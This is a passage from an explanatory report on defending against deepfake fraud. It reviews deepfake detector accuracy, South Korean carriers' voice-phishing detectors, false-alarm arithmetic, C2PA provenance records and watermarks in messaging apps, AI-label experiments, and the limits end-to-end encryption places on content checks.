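Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested that situation more directly in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, running 108 live video sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and with someone else's face in the other 72, using one of two real-time face-swapping tools. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by a random series of at least five actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face.

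A classifier trained without examples from either tool reached an AUC of 88% on the still segment and 99% when the researchers averaged its scores across the actions. The complete system missed two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, a false positive rate of 11.1%.

The classifier scored higher against both tools when volunteers moved their heads, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Changes of expression made no clear difference. When volunteers covered part of the face, the classifier's AUC against one of the tools was 84%, compared with 91% when they sat still. Fortune (2022) passed on experts' advice to ask a caller to press a finger into the side of their nose. Such advice can go out of date without the people who follow it noticing.

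Actions also took longer in the fake sessions, with median times of 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two tools, compared with 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions. Part of that difference came from the time the software needed to produce and transmit the fake picture, and a poor connection could slow a genuine caller by as much.

These are the best results for video in this field, but the sample was small. All six volunteers belonged to one broad ethnic group, and the researchers left out sessions that timed out. Four wrong rejections are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. The method also requires the caller to do something, so it suits a bank checking a new customer's identity better than a family's weekly video call.

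Software can also detect deepfakes without asking the caller to do anything. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a system that tracks where people look during a two-person video call. It was right 82.5% of the time on the researchers' own data set. The system might mistake people with strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes, for deepfakes, because the researchers did not have time to make sure their data represented such people.

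### Voices on the phone

Codecs compress sound for transmission, which discards some of the traces that voice detectors rely on. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) tested two detectors on ASVspoof 2021, a standard set of real and synthetic speech, under seven codec conditions. They found that both detectors made more errors when the codecs in the test did not match those in training. The first detector used 36 measurements of each utterance, including vocal tract resonances and the melody of the speech, and its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. The second used only four measurements, all of the lowest resonance, and its rate rose from 17.0% to 22.9%, a smaller increase largely because it started out worse. Both are simpler than the neural networks in commercial products, which do better on clean speech, so a commercial detector might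 not lose as much accuracy.

Neural codecs also make detection harder, because they rebuild speech with networks similar to those that synthesise it. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applied seven of them to three standard test sets, and detection got sharply worse, even for systems that otherwise held up well. The most fragile detectors had been trained on real speech passed through a codec to stand in for fakes. They had learned to treat the codec's traces as a sign of forgery, which is a serious flaw if genuine callers use a similar codec.

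Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors made more errors as the bitrate fell. At low bitrates with the DAC and EnCodec codecs, detectors mainly mistook genuine speech for fake. With X-Codec, the larger problem was missed fakes. Calling apps usually lower the bitrate when a connection is weak, so detectors could mistake the speech of people with poor coverage for fake more often than other people's.

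Kim and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to retrain a codec to keep the traces that detectors need at the same bitrate. Several detectors improved, although only one of them had guided the training. Calling companies are well placed to use this result because they choose the codec. Watermarks also have to survive transmission. In *AI 보이스피싱 탐지 기준 생긴다*, 박 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea that South Korea's telecommunications standards body adopted a common test in December 2026 for finding watermarks in noisy or degraded AI speech.

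None of these tests involved a live phone call, and there is little research on live calls. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 papers on deepfake detection published between 2017 and 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 covered face swaps and talking-head video of public figures. Another 111 covered voices, but nearly all of those tested pre-recorded utterances. None of the papers had real-time detection in a call as its main subject, and none of 13 widely cited benchmarks tested it. The keyword search covered computer security conferences poorly, so it probably missed some work, but that would not explain so large an imbalance. Raza lists several open problems, including raising an alarm quickly enough, coping with phone codecs and with software that fills gaps left by lost packets, and keeping false positives down.

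### How much speech a detector needs

Detectors need a sample of speech or video to analyze. LG Uplus says its voice detector needs about five seconds of speech, according to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. The Zoom plugin from Reality Defender, a detection company, takes 10 to 15 seconds of footage after someone presses a button to scan a particular participant. A three-second voice message may be too short for either.

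Longer calls create a different problem, because a detector that runs throughout the call has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it checks the voice every five seconds, with a 1% false positive rate per check. A ten-minute call would then include 120 checks. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Checks on the same voice are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the false positive rate for clips is still a poor guide to the rate for whole calls. A service can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious results in a row, but its warnings will then come later.

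### Can people do better?

Shykula and colleagues also tested human viewers on their clips. In 232 sessions, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips and marked each one as real or fake. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips. They caught 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% of the older Celeb-DF++ fakes, so the newer generators made the task much harder. Averaged over real and fake clips, the viewers were right about 64% of the time, about the same as the best detector at its equal error rate.

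People and software made different mistakes, though. Viewers caught only 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a starting photograph, about the same rate at which they called real clips fake. Two of the detectors had AUCs above 80% on those clips. Viewers caught 77% of Grok Imagine's fakes, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 50%. A software warning could therefore help people catch fakes they would otherwise miss, provided they did not trust it too much.

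Evidence about listeners is weaker. LG Uplus, which says people cannot hear the difference, has a detector to promote, and the Fideuram chairman who believed a lawyer's cloned voice is only one case. The muted clips of strangers also lack the context of a real conversation, in which an employee who knows the finance chief can notice an odd turn of phrase or ask about last week's meeting. But that employee expects to see the finance chief, and so has no reason to check the edge of his face for flaws.

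### Systems in use

In August 2026, the German research organisation Fraunhofer presented a warning system for video meetings that checks for both fake faces and fake voices. It shows participants a running estimate of how likely a deepfake is. Fraunhofer says the software can analyse a meeting on the user's own machine, without sending images or sound to a server, if the machine has a modern graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. High-performance laptops can meet that requirement, but typical phones and office computers fall far short of it. A company could instead run the analysis on a secure server for its most important meetings.

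Martin Steinebach, who heads the department behind the system, says detection is difficult in meetings because compression removes image traces that earlier methods relied on and the quality changes with the network. Blur filters, lighting and background noise also alter genuine video. His team therefore adds the same kinds of interference to its training data, which for sound included about 19,000 genuine and 160,000 fake recordings. Steinebach says that creating deepfakes was almost harder than detecting them with such a system, but Fraunhofer's account gives no error rates, and the system is still a proof of concept. The user still has to decide whether the media is genuine, and Steinebach expects them to ask specific questions or call back on another channel when the probability of a deepfake rises.

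In March 2026 Zoom announced built-in, real-time alerts for synthetic audio or video in meetings. Its marketplace also offers detectors from Pindrop, Reality Defender and Resemble AI (The Next Web, 2026). To judge how far to trust an alert, customers need the false positive rate on ordinary meetings, but independent figures for these tools are scarce.

The fullest record of detection in use comes from South Korea, where all three mobile carriers now warn customers about suspicious calls. *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, describes LG Uplus's system, which runs several models on the customer's phone. One detects speech and another transcribes it. A small language model trained on anonymised recordings of real frauds then checks whether the conversation is a scam. A separate module checks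 the audio for signs of synthesis. If either flags the call, the customer hears an alert and sees a pop-up during the call.

LG Uplus reported 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, but the case study doesn't include a false positive rate. Accuracy alone is a poor measure when fakes are rare. If one call in 10,000 were fake, a program that never flagged a call would be right 99.99% of the time.

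The detection figures are hard to interpret. According to a second GSMA case study, LG Uplus found over 5,500 manipulated-voice calls in the first month and prevented losses of 290 billion won. Korean police recorded 23,360 voice phishing cases of every kind in 2025, with losses of 1,257.8 billion won. That is about 1,950 cases a month across all carriers, so LG Uplus's detector flagged nearly three times as many calls as police recorded cases nationwide in an average month. Failed attempts may explain much of this gap, since they rarely enter police statistics, but some of the flagged voices may have been harmless, such as automated reminders. The savings estimate comes to about 53 million won per detected call, close to the average loss of 54 million won per recorded case, so it is plausible only if nearly every flagged call was a fraud that would otherwise have succeeded.

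KT, another of the three carriers, published more. When its service launched in January 2025, it analysed what callers said but did not yet look for synthetic voices. After two months, KT reported 90.3% accuracy over 1,528 calls that the service had marked "caution" or "danger", according to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. This figure seems to be the share of alarms that were correct, and it doesn't measure how many scams went unflagged. KT linked 392 of the calls, about a quarter, to numbers on a police blacklist or to callers posing as police or prosecutors, and admitted false alarms on calls about bills and payments. The trade website Commsrisk pointed out in *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* that KT gave no figure for how often it treated a legitimate call as a scam.

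KT analysed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 and reported 91.6% accuracy, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*. At the end of July 2025, it added detection of synthetic voices and known criminals' voices. In November 2026, it launched a third version that also analyses speaking style, according to Edaily's *"말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다"…KT, AI 탐지 3.0 출시* (2026).

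*AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (박, 2026, ZDNet Korea) reports that by September 2026 the carriers had issued 5,782 warnings for voices that matched known criminals. In the first year of a government campaign against voice phishing, recorded cases fell by 39.9%, from 20,900 to 12,554, and losses fell by 43.2%. The warnings may have contributed, but they were one part of a broad campaign, and these totals don't isolate their effect.

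Keeping a voice detector up to date requires recordings of real calls. LG Uplus had trained its language models on transcripts, which contain none of the acoustic features that mark a voice as synthetic. In August 2026 the company therefore began collecting original call audio from customers who consent and storing it on its servers for 18 months, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화*, a report in the Korean newspaper ET News. A law that required every service to detect fake voices would push other companies to collect similar recordings.

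The Korean services also differ from most proposals for a detection duty because much of their work is recognising scams, whether the speaker is a person or a machine. Microsoft's *Protection in Teams as Modern Threats Evolve* (2026) describes a related approach, in which Teams alerts users to callers who appear to be impersonating a brand. Such warnings still work when a fraudster uses his own voice, and an honest caller with an artificial voice should not trigger them.

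### What rare fakes do to alarms

Even a perfect detector would flag harmless uses of AI, and a real one will also flag some calls that involve no AI. Whether these false alarms far outnumber the correct ones depends largely on how rare fakes are.

If 100 out of 1,000,000 calls were fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls would flag 95 of the fakes and 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Only 95 of its 10,094 warnings, or 0.94%, would be correct.

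The same detector could instead screen 1,000 high-risk calls, such as requests for an urgent transfer to a new account. If 50 of them are fake, it catches 47.5 of the fakes on average and wrongly flags 9.5 of the 950 genuine calls. About 83% of its alarms are then correct, although the detector itself has not improved.

Let *p* be the share of calls that are fake, *s* the share of fakes the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. In the first example, raising *s* from 95% to 100% would still leave about 99% of the alarms wrong.

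The 95% and 1% are also generous. The table repeats the sum with error rates from two of the tests above.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine calls flagged | Every call: 1,000,000 calls, 100 fake | Risky moments: 1,000 calls, 50 fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 95% | 1% | 95 right, 9,999 wrong (0.9% right) | 47.5 right, 9.5 wrong (83% right) |
| Video with challenges, Firc and colleagues | 97.2% | 11.1% | 97 right, about 111,000 wrong (0.09% right) | 49 right, 106 wrong (32% right) |
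| Voice with mismatched codecs, Sukhdeve and colleagues | 76.5% | 23.5% | 77 right, about 235,000 wrong (0.03% right) | 38 right, 223 wrong (15% right) |

A company could reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold than either test used, but it would miss more fakes. The illustrative detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 10,500 for half of its alarms across all calls to be correct. The 36 genuine sessions in Firc and colleagues' experiment and the 271 genuine clips in DF26 are too few to confirm such a rate. At that rate, a tester would need more than 100,000 genuine calls to expect ten false alarms. A carrier with KT's volume of calls could run that test, and a regulator considering a detection duty could reasonably ask for the result before imposing one.

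Checking only high-risk calls would miss more fakes. If the 1,000 high-risk calls came from the same million, they would contain only 50 of the 100 fakes. Checking them alone would catch about 47 fewer fakes than checking every call, but would avoid nearly 10,000 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm does. Cutting off 10,000 genuine calls by mistake would be intolerable. But if an alarm prompts the employee to ring a colleague back before paying, each mistake takes only a few minutes, and the employee should probably make that call at a risky moment anyway.

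The detector also clears some fake calls. In the high-risk example, it clears 943 calls, two or three of which are fake. With the phone-codec error rates, it clears about 738, of which 12 are fake. An employee who sees a call marked as safe may skip the call back that would have exposed the fraud, so a service would do better to show nothing when the detector clears a call.

The 5% rate of fakes in the high-risk group is an assumption, and achieving it would depend on someone picking out the high-risk calls. Banks and employers can do this fairly easily because they know when money is about to move. A video service could let the host switch on detection for high-risk meetings, as Reality Defender's plugin already does for a chosen participant. A phone company has less information about a call to a pensioner, but it may know that the number has never called before, or its software may detect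 that the caller has begun to talk like a fraudster, as the Korean services do. A detector that examined the voice only after such a sign would check far fewer genuine calls, and its alarms would be right much more often than if it checked every call.

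## Can a messaging service pass on proof of where a file came from?

If the tool that made a file attaches a signed record of its origin, a messaging service would only have to deliver the record along with the file. Checking the record involves almost no guesswork, whereas a detector has to work out from the sound or picture alone whether software made it.

### How a signed record works

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded and Google helps steer. Apps usually show the records to users under the name Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) sets out the format in version 2.3 of its specification.

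Suppose a user asks a commercial image generator for a picture. The generator writes several short statements about the file, which the C2PA standard calls assertions. One describes how the file was made, and C2PA tells generators to include a code there meaning that a trained algorithm produced the media. Another contains a hash, a short string computed from the file's bytes that changes completely if even one byte changes. The generator then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key that its company keeps secret. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which the generator embeds in the image file. The hash of the image leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifest, since a file cannot contain a hash of itself.

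The receiver's software checks that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list, and uses the public key in the certificate to verify the signature. It then recomputes the hashes, which will no longer match if somebody has changed an assertion from "trained algorithm" to "camera" or painted over a face in the image. An editing program that supports the standard avoids this failure by adding a new manifest and keeping the old one as history. Google says its Photos app does this even for a crop, if the photo already has credentials.

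A valid record proves that a particular signer made particular statements about a particular file, but those statements may still be false or incomplete. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says that promoters of C2PA have sometimes overstated what it does, and that the check misses changes in the parts of the file it skips, which can hold ordinary metadata as well as the manifest. A simpler trick is to run an AI-generated image through editing software that signs its work but leaves out the image's AI origin. The resulting record is valid but doesn't tell the receiver that the image is AI-generated.

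### How a watermark differs

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so an app cannot remove it by dropping the file's metadata. In an image, the generator changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching decoder can find. PixelSeal, an open system from Meta that *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) evaluated, hides 256 bits in each image. In an image without the watermark, about 128 of the decoder's bits would match the expected ones by chance. If the bits are independent and a checker requires 176 matches, about one in a billion unmarked images would pass. Classifiers have not shown a false positive rate nearly that low.

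The main drawback is that a decoder normally recognises only one company's watermark. WhatsApp cannot look for SynthID, Google's watermark, unless Google lets it. Companies hesitate to publish their decoders because an attacker could keep altering an image until the decoder no longer found the mark. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), advises extra safeguards, such as several watermarks at once, before a company opens its decoder to the public. Google lets people use its own tools to check whether AI made a picture. They had done so 50 million times before the feature reached Search and Chrome, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*.

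How well watermarks last is less clear. Young and colleagues describe robust versions that withstand some alterations, but staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection say that screenshot tools, compression and image editors can strip watermarks fairly easily. The staff also describe a forgery in which someone runs a genuine photograph through an AI system that adds only a watermark, and can then dismiss the photograph as a fake.

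Watermarks and signed records can support each other. A watermark may have room for little more than an identifier, but the identifier can lead to a full copy of the signed record in an online store. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes "durable" credentials that combine both with a fingerprint, which is a summary of the image's appearance that software can look up in a database. Young and colleagues think a signed record recovered through a watermark can be reliable enough to show the public, but would reserve fingerprints for manual investigations.

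### From the generator to the receiver

A user on OpenAI's forum checked an image from one of the company's generators and found both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. The user then uploaded the same file to ChatGPT, and the copy inside the chat seemed to have lost the record, according to *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*

Suppose the user now sends the original to a friend on WhatsApp in the usual way. To save data, the app on the phone decodes the picture, compresses it again and writes a new file without the manifest. Copying the manifest into the new file would not be enough, because compression changes nearly every byte and the hash would no longer match. The watermark may survive the compression.

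If the user sends the same image as a document, WhatsApp doesn't change the file, so the record arrives intact. A screenshot is a new picture, so it has no record. Anyone can also delete an image's record with free software, without changing the picture or breaking any cryptography.

Audio of a cloned voice can lose its record of origin even more easily. A fraudster could play it through a virtual microphone while the app records a voice message, as Marco Rubio's impersonator may have done on Signal. The app would create a new audio file without ever receiving the original or its record, so a rule against stripping records would make no difference.

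### What the apps do with the data

Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones, began displaying Content Credentials in September 2026. A user can press and hold a photo, video or audio clip to see whether it came from a camera or microphone and whether somebody edited it with AI, according to Android Authority's *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (2026). If the file has no Content Credentials, the app shows nothing.

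Evidence about other apps is thinner. TraceMute, which offers a metadata-removal tool, and *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata?*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, both compare messaging apps. They mainly cover EXIF, the older, unsigned metadata that cameras add, such as time and location. *Durable Content Credentials*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, says that C2PA manifests sit in the same part of the file as EXIF and are usually lost with it.

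| Service | What happens to data attached to a photo | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google Messages on Android | Displays a C2PA record if the file has one | Android Authority |
| WhatsApp, sent as a photo | App compresses the photo again and most metadata disappears | TraceMute; SoftwareSeni says C2PA records disappear too |
| WhatsApp, sent as a document | All metadata arrives | TraceMute |
| Signal | App removes the metadata | TraceMute and *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata?* |
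| iMessage | Metadata arrives | TraceMute and *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata?* |
| Telegram, sent as a photo | Disputed | TraceMute says the app usually strips metadata; *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata?* says it does not |

WhatsApp has started to label AI-generated media in its channels, which broadcast to followers. A test version in August 2026 let channel administrators add an "AI content" label but not remove it afterwards, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026). WhatsApp may also apply the label itself when it detects AI-generated content. The article does not suggest that the label extends to private chats.

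Keeping the record helps only if the receiving service checks for it. In a March 2026 test by the publication Indicator, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta AI marks its images with a metadata field that IPTC designed, and the other platforms seem not to have checked it.

### Data about the tool and data about the person

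Signal has a good reason to strip metadata. TraceMute gives the example of a family photo that contains the coordinates of a playground, the phone's serial number and a thumbnail that still shows a face the sender cropped out. A civil servant who sends a journalist a photo taken at work could lose their job if it contained any of these kinds of metadata.

Data about the tool, such as the name of the AI model, is much less sensitive than data about the user. California's transparency law protects only "system provenance data", which nobody could reasonably link to a particular user. C2PA's format lets software separate the two. The signature covers a list of hashes, so a program can delete one assertion, such as the location, and declare the deletion in a new claim. The rest of the old manifest still passes the check.

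Some data about the tool can still lead to a person. California also requires large AI companies to mark their output with the time of creation and a unique identifier, where feasible. If the company keeps logs, the police could ask which account requested the image. That could help them find a fraudster, or help a repressive government find the author of a satirical picture. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the use of C2PA data in invasive identification schemes as a possible harm. The World Privacy Forum warns that companies could implement the standard in ways that override its privacy guidance.

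Photographers face a greater risk, because the signature may come from their own camera. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA for this and has built an alternative for the iPhone 18 Pro. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels, and Apple's servers turn them into a viewable photograph without letting Apple see it. Every finished image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two images came from the same phone. Gregory (2026), who directs WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has worked on such tools for more than a decade, praised Apple for separating trust from identity in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes ways for signers to stay pseudonymous or anonymous within C2PA.

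### Live calls

A live call has no finished file to hold a manifest. Version 2.3 of the standard added support for live video, which software can sign in segments. The software can either put a full manifest in every segment or send one at the start with temporary keys, then add only a small signature to each segment. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports that the temporary-key method added 0.56% to the data in a demonstration, compared with about 5% for full manifests in earlier work at low bitrates.

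C2PA says this feature is for broadcasting and streaming, and no calling service appears to use it. Calls would be harder to sign. At 24 kilobits per second, a packet with 20 milliseconds of speech takes up 60 bytes and a common type of signature 64, so signing every packet would more than double the data. One signature per second would add only about 2%, but the receiver would then need every packet from that second to recompute the signed hash, and calling apps normally carry on without lost packets.

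The value of a signature also depends on which part of the device signs the video. A calling app that signs whatever a virtual camera supplies will sign a deepfake if it is given one. The physical camera could sign instead, but the app compresses every frame before sending it and may also blur the background, so the receiver would not get the pixels that the camera signed. Watermarks suit calls better because they stay in the sound or picture, but they help only if the fraudster's tool adds one.

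### What a missing record means

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a C2PA record is evidence of where a file came from, but a missing record is not evidence either way. This is the most serious limit on using provenance data against fraud, because a dishonest sender can delete the record, take a screenshot, or use a downloaded model that never wrote one.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a checker would have to treat a missing provenance record as suspicious to deter people from removing records. This would require genuine media to carry records too, and very little does. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images IPTC had analysed by July 2026 (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest. An app that warned about every image without one would have flagged the other 6,830.

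Records are more useful when senders are honest or careless. A newspaper can show that a photograph is its own, and someone who receives a striking AI-generated picture from a friend can learn where it came from before forwarding it.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels on written messages have had modest effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

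*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most earlier experiments. Half the participants read a text with an AI label and half read it without one. The label made the text seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

Images matter more for deepfakes, and labels on them can mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw true and false claims illustrated with AI-generated or human-made pictures. Labels made them less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated pictures, but also more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI-generated pictures. They seem to have taken the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. An experiment that showed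 only misleading AI-generated images could not have found these side effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) identifies this weakness in earlier work.

Research on warnings about disputed content has found a similar problem, the "implied truth effect". According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when only some items have a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how they chose which items to label. It is reasonable to expect the same effect from AI labels in a chat app, where a deepfake without a record would appear among pictures with honest labels.

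Suppose a user receives 1,000 images, of which 100 are AI-generated, and one of those 100 is a fraud. Senders leave the record on 60 of the harmless AI-generated images, and the app labels them. Of the 940 unlabelled images, 40 are AI-generated, which is about 4.3%, compared with 10% of all 1,000. An unlabelled image is therefore less likely to be AI-generated than one chosen from all 1,000, but it is slightly more likely to be a fraud, because the fraud is still among the 940. A user who takes a missing label as a sign of safety is wrong about fraud, which is the risk that matters most.

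None of these experiments tested a private message that seemed to come from a colleague, or a decision to send money. People may trust a message from a familiar name more than a stranger's post, which could make a label either more startling or easier to ignore.

### A duty not to strip

The best argument for requiring services to keep provenance data is how little they would have to do. A service that already delivers files unchanged would only have to keep doing so, without judging whether a picture is deceptive or reading anyone's messages. Young and colleagues advise platforms to preserve manifests and let users examine them. WITNESS (2025), in a submission to the Indian government, supports provenance data that protects privacy, with duties in proportion to each company's role.

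The argument is weaker for an encrypted service whose app compresses photos on the sender's phone. If the law only banned the app from deleting the manifest, the app could copy it into the compressed file, where it would fail the hash check. A receiver could not tell a compressed copy of a genuine photo from a fake with a genuine photo's manifest attached. Sending the original file would solve this, but it would use more data and could expose the sender's location.

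It would be better for the app to check the original record before compressing the photo. It could then remove the personal data and sign a new manifest that keeps the rest as history. This would all happen on the phone before encryption, so the company would still see nothing. Google Messages already encrypts many of its chats end to end and displays records on the receiver's phone, so encryption doesn't prevent an app from showing them there.

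This would take more work than leaving a file alone, and the receiver would have to trust software on a phone that the sender controls. A fraudster who extracted the signing key could sign a deepfake as a camera photo. Young and colleagues conclude that recording devices need secure hardware before anyone can be highly confident in the records they sign. Until phones have it, apps should be much more willing to pass on a record that AI made an image than a record that a camera took it. Few fraudsters would want to forge an AI record, except to discredit a real photograph, but a forged camera record would help them deceive people.

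Using an image's watermark to look up its lost record raises another privacy problem. If the receiver's app did this automatically, whoever ran the online database of records could learn which device had received which image. The app should therefore wait until the receiver asks.

The duty would have to cover data about the tool but not the person. Otherwise, Signal would have to give up a protection that some of its users depend on. The duty could also let senders turn the record off. This would weaken the duty very little, because a fraudster can already remove the record before opening the app.

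## What can be checked when messages are end-to-end encrypted?

An app can verify a provenance record inside an encrypted chat because the phones at either end run the check. Any other check on content must also run somewhere that holds a readable copy, and the company's ordinary servers do not hold one.

### Where the readable copy is

In a two-person chat, only the two people's devices hold the keys and the readable message. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) defines the promise of end-to-end encryption strictly. Nobody but the sender and the intended receivers should be able to learn anything about the content, including its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. Formally, an outsider who has the encrypted message and knows its length cannot guess any function of the content noticeably better than by chance. Whether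 a voice is AI-generated is one such function, so a company that received a yes or no for every voice clip would break the promise even if it never heard the clips.

Group video calls need a server in the middle, because few people's connections could send 40 copies of their video at once. To mix everyone's video into one stream, the server would need a readable copy. *How to build large-scale end-to-end encrypted group video calls*, by the Signal engineer peter-signal (2021), describes an alternative called selective forwarding. Each phone makes its own key, sends it to the other participants in encrypted Signal messages, and uses it to encrypt every video frame. The server forwards the frames but can't decrypt them. Whenever someone joins or leaves, every phone makes a new key and switches to it three seconds later, so that nobody can decrypt the parts of a call they were not in.

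*Secure Frame (SFrame)*, by Omara, Uberti and colleagues, sets out an internet standard for the same arrangement, with two layers of encryption. The server can remove the outer layer, which protects the routing information, but only the participants can remove the inner layer, which protects the sound and picture. The receiving app must discard any frame that fails to decrypt, so the server cannot add an "AI-generated" label to the picture. The company could show a notice beside the video, but would have to base it on something other than the video.

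WhatsApp's relays handle well over a billion calls a day under similar limits, according to *Calling Relay Infrastructure at WhatsApp scale* (Xie, 2024). Because the relays cannot shrink a video for someone on a slow connection, phones with good connections send both a high-quality and a low-quality copy, and the relay picks which one to forward. Each phone also sends its volume level so the relay can work out who is speaking. That level would probably count as content under Knodel and colleagues' definition, since it depends on the sound. Knodel and colleagues accept that even the best encrypted apps share small amounts of such information for features like link previews. A one-word verdict on whether a face is fake would be just as small, but the company would use it to judge the caller rather than to carry the call.

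### Default or option

Calls on WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's FaceTime are end-to-end encrypted by default. Discord finished moving its voice and video calls to end-to-end encryption in March 2026, across phones, browsers and game consoles, but has no current plans to do the same for text. The main business meeting services hold the encryption keys by default. The companies' pages, including Google's, Microsoft's *Use end-to-end encryption for Teams meetings* and Zoom's *7.3 End-to-End Encryption*, list what users lose by turning on end-to-end encryption.

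| Service | End-to-end encryption | What users lose by switching it on |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Signal and FaceTime calls | Default | Nothing to switch on |
| Discord calls | Default, except "stage channels" for large audiences | Nothing to switch on |
| Zoom meetings | Option | Cloud recording, joining before the host, joining by phone line or web browser |
| Microsoft Teams meetings | Option with a paid Premium licence | Recording, captions, transcription, joining by phone line; 200 participants at most |
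| Teams one-to-one calls | Option, if the employer allows it and both people switch it on | Recording, captions, transcription, call transfer |
| Google Meet calls | Option between personal accounts | In-call messages, reactions, polls, reporting abuse |

End-to-end encryption would also disable a deepfake detector that runs on the company's servers, and fraudsters could take advantage of that. On Teams, the organiser decides whether to encrypt a meeting this way. In the Arup case the criminals sent the invitation, so on a service like Teams they could have disabled such a detector by turning on encryption.

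Defaults also affect how many people use a feature. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Ends End-To-End DM Encryption*, Meta's Messenger has encrypted chats end to end by default since 2023, while Instagram offered the same protection only as an option and withdrew it on 8 May 2026. Meta said very few people had switched it on. Sifaoui (2026) replies in *Built to fail* that few people could have been expected to use a setting that was off by default and available only in some regions. The same reasoning applies to scam or deepfake warnings that users have to find and turn on themselves.

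### Four places for a check

| Where the check runs | What it examines | Who learns the result | What the user can refuse | What the company can show a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's device, before encryption | The file, or the camera and microphone input | The sender, the receiver or the company, depending on the design | Possibly nothing, though a determined sender can evade it | That the official app contains the check |
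| Receiver's device, after decryption | What the receiver sees and hears | The receiver | The whole feature, if it is optional | The model, laboratory results and anonymous totals |
| Sealed environment on the company's servers | Whatever the user's device sends there | The user | Each use, if it is optional | Signed evidence of which program is running |
| Company's records | Accounts, timing, contacts and message sizes | The company | Very little, short of leaving | Suspensions, appeals and their outcomes |

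The sender's device is a poor place to look for fraud because a fraudster controls it and can install a modified app or play a cloned voice into an unmodified one. Apple and Google offer ways for a company to check that its real app is running, but these don't show that a real person is speaking into the microphone. An honest sender's app could still mark a clip as AI-generated and put the mark inside the encrypted message, where only the receiver would see it. If the app reported what it found to the company or the police, it would be doing client-side scanning, which has divided lawmakers for years.

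### Checks that phones already run

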